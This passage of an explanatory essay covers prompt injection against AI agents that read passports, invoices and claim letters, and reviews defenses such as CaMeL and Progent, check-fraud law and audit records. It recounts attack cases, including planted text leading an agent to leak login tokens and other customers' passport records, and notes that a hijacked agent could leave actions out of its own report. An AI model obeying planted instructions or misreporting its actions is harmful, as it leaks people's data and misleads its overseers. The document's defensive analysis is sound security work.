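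Ordinary access controls aren't enough, because they check whether the agent's account may open a record, not who prompted the agent to open it. Limits on the agent's access also have to work as intended. In another of TrendAI's experiments, an agent that answered support tickets used a connector that was meant to give it read-only access to a database. The connector had a flaw that allowed changes, and text in a ticket led the agent to exploit it and copy secret login tokens into a comment that the attacker could read.

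The connector's developers had stopped supporting it in July 2025, but a version with the flaw, downloaded more than 100,000 times, remained available until early 2026. Setting the limits in the database itself would have been safer. If the agent's account had lacked permission to open the table of tokens, a flaw in the connector would not have exposed them.

In TrendAI's passport attack, the planted passage made the agent copy other customers' records into the authority field, and the attacker then saw them on a verification page. The table covers what would have happened if the bank had added one control at a time.

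| Control | Step it stops | What the passage could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A reader with no tools | Looking up other customers | Make the reader return false details for the applicant |
| Strict limits on every field | Copying whole records into the authority field | Put one stranger's name, passport number and birth date in the matching fields |
| Access only to the applicant's record | Looking up other customers | Change the applicant's own record |
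| Approval by bank staff before the page appears | Showing the records to the attacker | Collect the records and hope that staff miss them |

With the first control, the language model receives the text of one passport and returns a list of fields, and an ordinary program writes them to the database. The model should start afresh with each passport so that it has no details from earlier customers to reveal. An attacker could still make it return a false name, but printing a false name on the passport would have the same effect.

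In *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Bulatov argues that language models should never receive the raw text of identity documents. Bulatov's company sells conventional OCR software, so it would benefit if others followed this advice. Still, the advice is practical for passports, whose machine-readable zone has a fixed format, but harder to follow for invoices, which every supplier lays out differently.

TrendAI's schema failed to stop the leak because its issuing authority field accepted any text. An attacker needs only one such field to hold the data, however strict the others are. The bank could limit the field to known authorities, or replace it with the issuing state's three-letter code from the machine-readable zone.

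Strict formats don't stop every leak, because a stranger's passport number also passes the format check, including the check digit. If the agent can open other customers' records, an attacker might get one person's details with each picture uploaded. Restricting access is therefore the more important control. The program should take the customer's identity from the login, never from the passport or the model, and the database should refuse requests for anyone else's record.

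If an agent that reads passports can open only the applicant's own record, instructions planted in the passport can give the applicant almost no access they didn't already have. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend the same rule for an assistant that books appointments. They point out that it doesn't protect the user from instructions written by other people, such as those in a hotel's description of its rooms.

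An invoice poses the same problem. The agent works for the office, but the text comes from a supplier who has no access to the accounts. An agent with only the supplier's permissions couldn't record the invoice. The office can bring the agent's permissions closer to the supplier's by letting it create a draft bill for that supplier but not pay the bill or change the supplier's details.

### Asking the right person

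TrendAI's system prompted someone to confirm the extracted fields, but that person was the attacker. To be useful, confirmation must come from someone the change would harm, through a channel the document can't influence. If a letter gives new bank details for a supplier, a clerk should call the number already in the office's records, not the one in the letter. The clerk should also see the exact change the program is about to make, because an agent's summary could leave something out.

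The office also has to consider every route data can leave by. Bulatov writes that the passport agent sent the stolen records to an outside address, but in TrendAI's own account the records appeared on the bank's verification page. Blocking the agent's internet access would have stopped the leak Bulatov describes but not the one TrendAI describes.

Confirmation becomes less reliable if people have to do it too often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An office that receives 5,000 documents a day and confirms 2% of them by phone has to make 100 calls, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. It makes sense to save calls for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as changing bank details or releasing other people's data.

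### Deciding what to do before reading the page

Some newer designs for agents accept that a model may obey a planted instruction and try to keep the instruction from affecting which actions the system takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, describe six:

- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
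- **Plan, then execute.** The agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside text, and can't change the plan afterward.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another program combines the answers.
- **Dual models.** One model has tools but never reads outside text. Another reads the text but has no tools.
- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a complete program for the task before it reads any outside text.
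- **Context minimization.** The software removes text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" gives the example of an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction planted in any of them could make it send something else. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The most a planted instruction can then do is get its own file counted as an invoice, which a fake invoice could do without one.

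CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and nine co-authors published in 2025, combines a program written in advance with two separate models. It could process the $1,480 invoice as follows:

1. A model that has seen only the office's request writes a short program to read the invoice, find the supplier in the office's records and create a payment.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the due date.
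3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with the office's rules. For example, a rule could allow payments only to account numbers from the office's own records.

A sentence on the invoice can't add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads the page. It also can't redirect the payment to a new account, because the software would label that account number as coming from the invoice. It could still change the amount, so the office would need to check that against the purchase order.

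### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test these designs with AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with 629 combinations of a task and an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the results that CaMeL's developers reported. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. None of the attacks it was designed to prevent succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens (units of text) as the agent without it.

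Other papers report a much larger drop in completed tasks. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 31% of the tasks under attack. Without attacks, it completed 29 of the 97 tasks, and SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents its own system, reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security rules switched on.

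The SecureClaw tests used an adapted version of CaMeL, and researchers with a competing system have little reason to get the best out of it. The tests also differed in their models and settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested CaMeL with teams of agents, generally found smaller losses with the strongest models. But according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's rules are so strict that they make many of the tasks impossible, which a better model wouldn't change. That paper's own system completed more tasks but became somewhat less secure when it let outside information influence an action after an explicit approval.

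Simpler restrictions can also reduce how much work an agent completes. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested an agent that could use only the tools it had chosen in advance. On banking tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its work. When the researchers strengthened the written instructions instead, the agent completed 87.7%, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded. The 1.9% comes from testing one model against a fixed set of attacks, so it could rise with a different model or a more determined attacker.

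The same researchers found that one of their own safeguards, a list of approved email addresses, had never operated during the tests. An office could make the same mistake, so it should check that each control blocks something it is meant to block.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Averaged over three areas of work, it reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. On banking tasks, successful attacks fell from 19.0% to 1.9% while the completion rate stayed at 31.9%. An attack designed to get around Progent did no better on average. These results are only modest evidence that such rules withstand a skilled attacker, because the agent used a small, weak model. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, also develops tools of this kind.

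An office that processes invoices may lose less than these tests suggest. AgentDojo agents have to work out a plan for each new request, but most invoices need the same few steps, which a programmer can write once and test. Nobody has measured the loss for such a system.

An office can't fix every step in advance for unusual documents, such as a letter that disputes a bill or asks for a refund, because the letter has to influence what the office does next. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested agents on tasks that change as the work proceeds. With several defenses, GPT-4o had finished most of its AgentDojo tasks, but it finished a much smaller share of these, partly because the defenses blocked legitimate work. An office could let a program with fixed steps process routine invoices and send everything else to a clerk.

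Separating the plan from the document also doesn't ensure that the system reads the document correctly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The researchers added more models to check what the agent saw, but fake cookie notices and altered pixels still got past them. The attacks couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could mislead the agent about which planned steps to take. An office would face the same problem if, for example, its plan called for paying or rejecting a bill depending on how the model read the page.

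### When the answer is the target

The main weakness of all these controls is that they limit a model's actions but don't protect its judgment. Suppose an insurer uses a model with no tools to read claim letters. The model can open only the claimant's file, and it must answer "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a person". If a sentence planted in the letter makes it answer "pay" to a claim it should have refused, none of the controls will block the answer, because "pay" is a permitted answer and applies to the claim it was asked to assess.

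Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks job applicants. A separate model scores each CV, so an instruction planted in one can't lower another applicant's score, but it can still raise the score of the applicant who planted it. They observe that an especially good-looking CV could do this too, but an unqualified applicant may find it much easier to plant a sentence than to invent a convincing career.

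Summaries have the same weakness. If a planted instruction makes a model leave out an exclusion in a contract, someone who reads the summary may make the wrong decision even though the system took no action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly said their system does not try to prevent this kind of harm.

An insurer can limit the damage by asking the model for facts instead of a decision. The model could extract the policy number, the date of the accident and the cost of the repair. An ordinary program would compare them with the insurer's and the repair shop's records, then apply the policy's rules. A planted sentence could make the model return false information, but the claimant could also have put false information in the letter, and the comparison would catch either one. This doesn't work for questions that need judgment, such as whether the damage fits the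 claimant's story.

For those questions, the model could quote the passage that supports each of its conclusions, so that a person can check the quotations against the letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this for summaries of product reviews and point out that it creates more work for the reader and may not reveal what the model ignored. A quotation can show that the claimant reported a burst pipe, but not that the model skipped a paragraph admitting that the pipe had leaked for months, so anyone deciding a large claim still needs to read the letter.

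For small claims, the insurer may prefer to accept some losses and cap them. Limits on payment amounts gave little protection when a sentence on a small invoice could change a supplier's bank details, but they work better once the model has no tools and an ordinary program makes the payments. Suppose the program handles 10,000 claims a year and pays up to $500 on each without human review. If 1% of the claims contained a planted sentence that worked, the insurer would lose at most $50,000 a year. The program would also have to limit the total paid on each policy, or a claimant could split one large claim into many small ones.

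## What records would prove what happened?

In 2006 a US appeals court had to decide which of two banks should lose $133,026 over a check that no longer existed. In *Wachovia Bank, N.A. v. Foster Bancshares, Inc*, available on FindLaw, Judge Richard Posner wrote that MediaEdge had written a check to CMP Media from its Wachovia account. Choi then deposited a check at Foster Bank that looked the same but had Choi's name on it. Wachovia paid, and Choi withdrew the money and vanished. By the time anyone discovered the fraud, Wachovia had destroyed the paper check, as it routinely did, and had only an image.

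The image couldn't show how the wrong name got there. Choi might have changed the name on the genuine check, or destroyed it and printed a near-perfect copy. An office investigating a bad payment by an AI agent could have a similar problem. It would know what the agent paid, but not whether the cause was a planted instruction, a scanner fault or an ordinary mistake by the model.

### Why the kind of fraud decides who pays

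Thieves often alter checks by washing them. According to Quina, they steal a check from the mail and remove the payee and the amount with a household chemical such as acetone, bleach or rubbing alcohol. They leave the signature, so they can write any name and sum on a signed check. A counterfeit check may look identical, but it is a new piece of paper.

The distinction matters because of *Price v. Neal*, an English case from 1762. The court held that a bank that pays a check with a forged signature must bear the loss because it is best placed to know its customer's signature. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with some variations, applies this rule to counterfeits. The loss from an altered check usually falls on the bank that accepted the deposit. As the Federal Reserve Board's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2018) explains, that bank is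 arguably better placed to inspect the check and notice that the amount is unusual for the depositor. Wachovia therefore wanted the court to treat Choi's check as altered, and Foster wanted it treated as counterfeit.

The Missouri check, which a criminal made from a picture of a genuine one, shows the effect of the rule. Quina reports that the court called it a counterfeit because nobody had changed the original sheet, which put the loss on the paying bank, Focus Bank. *Provident Sav. Bank, F.S.B. v. Focus Bank* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, gives the amount as $150,520. Focus Bank had complained that security features listed on the face of the check seemed to be missing, but it returned the check two weeks after receiving it, when the deadline was midnight on the next banking day.

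In the Wachovia case, Posner broke the tie in Wachovia's favor. Changing the payee's name was the classic alteration, and Foster had shown only that a counterfeit was possible, not that criminals commonly used that method. Posner also found it unclear which bank could have prevented the loss more cheaply, but noted that a bank that receives an unusually large check can delay the withdrawal. Foster hadn't shown that it would be reasonable for Wachovia to keep "mountains of paper checks" in case of a dispute.

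Less than five months later, another appeals court reached the opposite result. In *Chevy Chase Bank v. Wachovia Bank NA*, Shedd (2006) considered a check for $341,187.45 made out to a magazine publisher and deposited under another name. Wachovia's positive pay service had not compared the payee's name, and the bank had again destroyed the paper. The original might have had smudges, bleach marks or broken fibers. Wachovia lost because it had the burden of proof and, without the original, even its forensic expert couldn't say whether the check was altered or counterfeit.

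Judge Niemeyer disagreed, arguing that the image contained good evidence of alteration. The signature matched the genuine one, and the print lined up exactly with other checks from the same batch. Only the payee's name was in a different typeface, as if someone had typed it in later. A counterfeiter who copied a genuine check could also have matched the layout, so the layout is weak evidence against counterfeiting. The odd typeface is harder to explain that way, because someone printing a whole new check could have used the right one.

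Keeping the paper doesn't guarantee an answer either. The law firm Severson describes a dispute over a $200,000 check intended for the University of Chicago Law School. The FBI still had the original, but an expert who examined it could not tell whether it was altered or forged. The court followed Posner's rule and put the loss on the bank that took the deposit.

### A presumption for missing originals

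The Federal Reserve settled the conflict between the courts with a rule that took effect on January 1, 2019. By 2017 the Reserve Banks were receiving more than 99.99% of checks electronically, so banks could rarely produce the original. Under the rule, if two banks disagree about whether an electronic check or a printed substitute is altered or counterfeit, the court presumes it is altered.

The bank that took the deposit can rebut the presumption with evidence that the check was more likely counterfeit, or that nobody altered it. The presumption also ends if all the banks in the dispute can examine the original check. A scan isn't enough, because it would generally prove no more than the image the banks already have.

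Severson suggests comparing the disputed check with others from the same customer. An altered check should have the same borders, logos and background as the genuine ones, while a counterfeiter has to reproduce these and may make a mistake. A payee's name that is misaligned with the other print suggests alteration, because the check may have gone through a printer twice.

Texas Bankers Association's *Fraudulent Checks* describes a 2024 ruling on a check for more than $180,000. As in the MICR frauds of 1979 and 1980, the names on the check didn't match the numbers. Community Bank paid the check because the routing and account numbers belonged to one of its customers. JPMorgan, where the check was deposited, argued that the signature was forged and asked the court to dismiss the claim. The court let the main claim continue because neither bank's pleadings addressed whether the signature was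 genuine, so JPMorgan had not overcome the presumption.

A court can use a presumption to decide a case when there isn't enough evidence, but the presumption doesn't show what happened. That may be enough for two banks that only need to divide a loss. An office whose AI agent has made a bad payment also needs to know the cause, because replacing the scanner won't prevent another bad payment if the cause was a planted instruction.

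Courts have not required banks to keep original paper checks. *First American Bank v. Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta* (Posner, 2016) concerned a counterfeit check for $486,750.33 that a supposed client sent to an Illinois lawyer. The lawyer deposited it at Citizens Bank and forwarded the money to Japan. First American, which had paid the check, complained that Citizens had destroyed the original. Posner answered that banks "would drown in paper" if they had to keep every check, so they have no duty to keep the original after making an electronic substitute, as long as a record of its contents exists.

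The image lacked the warning box on the back of the check and any features that scanning can't capture, such as watermarks. First American hadn't shown that these details would have made it refuse payment. Despite the ruling, someone who expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, which can include paper mail. US federal courts apply different rules to lost electronic files and lost paper.

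### Custody from the envelope to the file

A chain of custody records who held an item, when, and what they did to it, from receipt to use as evidence. For paper, this means recording each transfer and storing the sheet where nobody can change it unnoticed. A digital file is easier than paper to copy exactly, but also easier to change without leaving a trace. Guideline 27037 (ISO/IEC, 2012) divides the handling of digital evidence into identifying, collecting, acquiring (copying the data) and preserving it. The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2016) has an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence.

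An office that scans its mail also has to document the scanning. Germany's information security agency, BSI, covers this in TR-RESISCAN, a guideline for organizations that want to destroy paper after scanning it. The guideline calls for a transfer note, which should let a court trace how the paper became a stored file. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Gescannte Dokumente als Beweismittel in prozessualen Verfahren* (2024), the note confirms that the scan matches the paper and should give the time, the person who made the scan and anything unusual that happened.

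The test specification from BSI (2020), which a newer version replaced in December 2024, requires staff to open letters carefully, keep the pages in order, scan any sticky note that matters, and check whether a document is a copy or shows obvious tampering. Someone must check the quality of at least a sample of scans, and the organization must decide in advance when staff may destroy originals. The tampering check would not reveal a planted sentence that the sender had printed with the rest of the invoice.

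An electronic seal can protect the scan afterward. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, stresses that the seal confirms proper scanning, not the truth of the document. In German courts, a properly scanned and sealed public document can have the same evidential value as the paper, but a scan of a private document, such as a supplier's invoice, can't, because a court can authenticate a private document only from the original. The archive considers it pointless to seal every scan and recommends sealing only documents that need special protection or are likely to end up in court. It also warns that seals weaken as technology advances, so the storage system has to preserve their value as evidence.

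### The scanners that changed digits

A carefully documented scan can still be wrong. David Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, describes scanning a construction plan in July 2013. The copy labeled one room as about 22 square meters and a much larger room as 14. In another scan, of a cost table, 65 had become 85. OCR was switched off, so the errors were in the scanned image itself.

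The machines saved space by cutting the page into small patches and grouping those that looked alike. They stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If the software grouped a small 6 with the 8s, the scan showed a sharp 8 in its place. A safer version of the method also stores the differences between each patch and its replacement so the original can be reconstructed, but Xerox's software apparently left this step out.

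Xerox first advised customers to use a higher quality setting. Kriesel then reproduced the error at that setting and at 300 dots per inch, and Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a correction, but Kriesel could not find out how many received it because Xerox sold the machines through many separate dealers and had no central list of customers. In March 2015 BSI banned the image format involved, JBIG2, for archiving.

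Without the paper or another record, nobody can tell whether a particular digit in a scan from these machines is right. Kriesel argues that the scans have no legal value, even if nobody finds an error in them. That is too strong as a general rule, because a purchase order could still confirm the amount on a faulty scan. Scanning the page again on the same machine may not reveal an error, because one of Kriesel's machines made the same errors every time, though another made different errors on each run.

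### A custody record for an AI-read document

An office that uses an AI agent has to keep a record of everything the model received and did, in addition to the scan.

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The paper and its envelope | What arrived, where it came from, and whether someone added text later |
| The first scan, before any clean-up or lossy compression | Whether the scanner changed anything |
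| The OCR text, with each word's position on the page | What the software read, and where |
| The model's full input, including the office's task and the exact page image | What could have influenced the model |
| The model's exact version and settings | Which system to test again |
| The model's output and every tool call, with its result | What the agent tried to do and what it did |
| Each approval, with what the person saw on the screen | Who agreed to what |

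The program that runs the tools should write the log of tool calls, because an agent following a planted instruction could leave something out of its own report of what it did. In TrendAI's passport test, such a log would have shown the agent looking up other customers.

An AI provider may shrink a page before its model reads it. The office can keep the exact image the model read by converting the page to an image within the provider's size limits and saving that image. It also needs to record the model's exact version, since a provider may later change the model behind a general product name.

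The office can protect these records with hashes, the short codes that reveal changes to the data in a passport chip. To protect the order of events as well, it can link the hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. If someone later changed the OCR text, its hash and every later one would stop matching. An employee who controlled the whole log could recalculate those hashes, so the office should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside who can confirm when it arrived.

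A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. If one of the faulty Xerox machines had turned a 6 into an 8, a hash computed a second later would not have revealed the error.

### Tracing one overpayment

Suppose an agent pays $7,480 on the repair firm's $1,480 invoice, and the firm closes before anyone notices. The office wants to recover the extra $6,000 from its insurer, the scanner's manufacturer or the company that supplied the agent. Each may refuse unless the office can show what went wrong. An investigator would look for the earliest record that contains the wrong amount.

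| Cause | Paper | First scan | OCR text | Payment request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or altered invoice | $7,480 | $7,480 | $7,480 | $7,480 |
| Scanner error | $1,480 | $7,480 | $7,480 | $7,480 |
| OCR error | $1,480 | $1,480 | $7,480 | $7,480 |
| Model error | $1,480 | $1,480 | $1,480 | $7,480 |
| Planted instruction | $1,480 and a sentence for the software | The same | The same | $7,480 |

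If the office has shredded the paper, it can't tell a forged invoice from a scanner error from its own records. The purchase order would show that $7,480 was wrong, but not whether the error came from the sender or the scanner. Someone could also have caused an OCR error deliberately, so the investigator should enlarge the scan and look for altered pixels around the amount.

Finding a planted sentence doesn't prove it caused the payment, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. To test this, the investigator can run the saved input many times, then cover the sentence in the page image, remove it from the OCR text and run the input again. The agent must use copies of its tools so the test doesn't send real payments.

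Suppose the agent requests $7,480 in 45 of 50 runs with the sentence and in one of 50 without it. If p₁ and p₀ are the error rates with and without the sentence, the chance that the sentence caused this particular error is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.90 − 0.02) / 0.90 ≈ 0.98

This assumes that the sentence never prevents a mistake the model would otherwise make, and that the test reproduces the original conditions. If the rates were 6% and 4%, the result would be only 33%, and 50 runs would be too few to show that the sentence had any effect. The sentence is the more likely cause only if it more than doubles the error rate. The office can't run the test if the provider has withdrawn the model.

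The office would then have to find out who planted the sentence. If the repair firm's own copy of the invoice also contains the sentence, it was probably there when the firm printed the page. If not, an examiner could compare the ink and print on the mailed sheet to see whether someone added it later. The physical traces that make paper riskier for an attacker than email are useful only if the office still has the paper. Even then, they may lead to a firm that used someone else's invoice template without noticing the extra sentence.

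### What is worth keeping

Keeping everything is possible but inconvenient. An office that receives 5,000 one-page documents a day, 250 days a year, collects 1.25 million sheets a year, enough to fill 500 boxes of 2,500 sheets each. An uncompressed color scan of an A4 page at 300 dots per inch takes about 26 megabytes, so a year of scans would take about 33 terabytes. Lossless compression would reduce this without changing any pixels.

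Northern Ireland's police, PSNI (2026), list lower storage costs among the benefits of scanning, but warn that a court may not admit the digital version. Banks would probably rarely need the original paper checks. According to the Federal Reserve Board, banks returned 0.015% of the checks that passed through the Reserve Banks in March 2018 because of a claim of alteration or forgery. At that rate, a bank that kept every check would store about 6,700 for each such claim. The board decided not to require banks to keep originals, and expected them to weigh the cost and perhaps keep checks for large amounts.

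An office with an AI agent could keep all its paper long enough to discover most problems. Sixty working days of mail would fill 120 boxes. The office could keep some documents longer, choosing them by what the agent did as well as by the amount, as it would for human review. The Bundesarchiv, however, tells German federal offices that if a scan is only a working copy, they must keep the paper for as long as the case file.

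Complete records also endanger privacy. If an office stores a passport scan, the OCR text and the model's full input, it has three copies of the same personal data. In TrendAI's test, the log of tool calls would have contained the strangers' records the agent looked up, so anyone who broke into the log could have stolen them again. The office can limit who can open the log, encrypt it, and delete each part on a schedule unless a dispute has begun.

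The office can keep the hashes after deleting the files, but they would be of little use on their own. A hash can confirm that someone else's copy matches the file the office received, but it can't recreate a missing page. Hashes of short entries, such as passport numbers, can also reveal the entries, because a computer can hash every possible number until one matches.

### Losses that the rules do not assign

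Check law offers only limited help with a payment an AI agent makes because of a planted instruction. The 2018 presumption applies only to disputes between banks over electronic or substitute checks, so it wouldn't decide a dispute over an invoice. Even on a check, a planted instruction might not count as an alteration. The Uniform Commercial Code defines an alteration as an unauthorized change that purports to modify someone's obligation, or an unauthorized addition to an incomplete check. An instruction to skip a security step doesn't change the payee or the amount.

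Posner's question about who could prevent a loss more cheaply doesn't settle who should pay for this one. The office could have limited the agent's permissions and compared the invoice with a purchase order, and the agent's supplier could have tested the agent once, on behalf of all its customers, against planted instructions. The sender is the obvious person to sue but, like Choi, may have disappeared with the money.

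A court would also have to decide what to assume if the records are missing. An office that deleted the model's input can't show that a planted sentence influenced the model, and if the supplier has withdrawn the model, the decisive test may be impossible. In the check cases, courts issued conflicting rulings in 2006, and a common presumption took effect more than twelve years later, even though that question had only two possible answers.

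Contracts can settle some of this sooner. The 2018 rule, for example, lets banks change its presumption by agreement. An office and its supplier could agree on who must keep which records, how long the supplier will keep an old model available for testing, and who bears a loss if nobody can establish its cause. But the contract wouldn't bind a customer whose passport details the agent had leaked.
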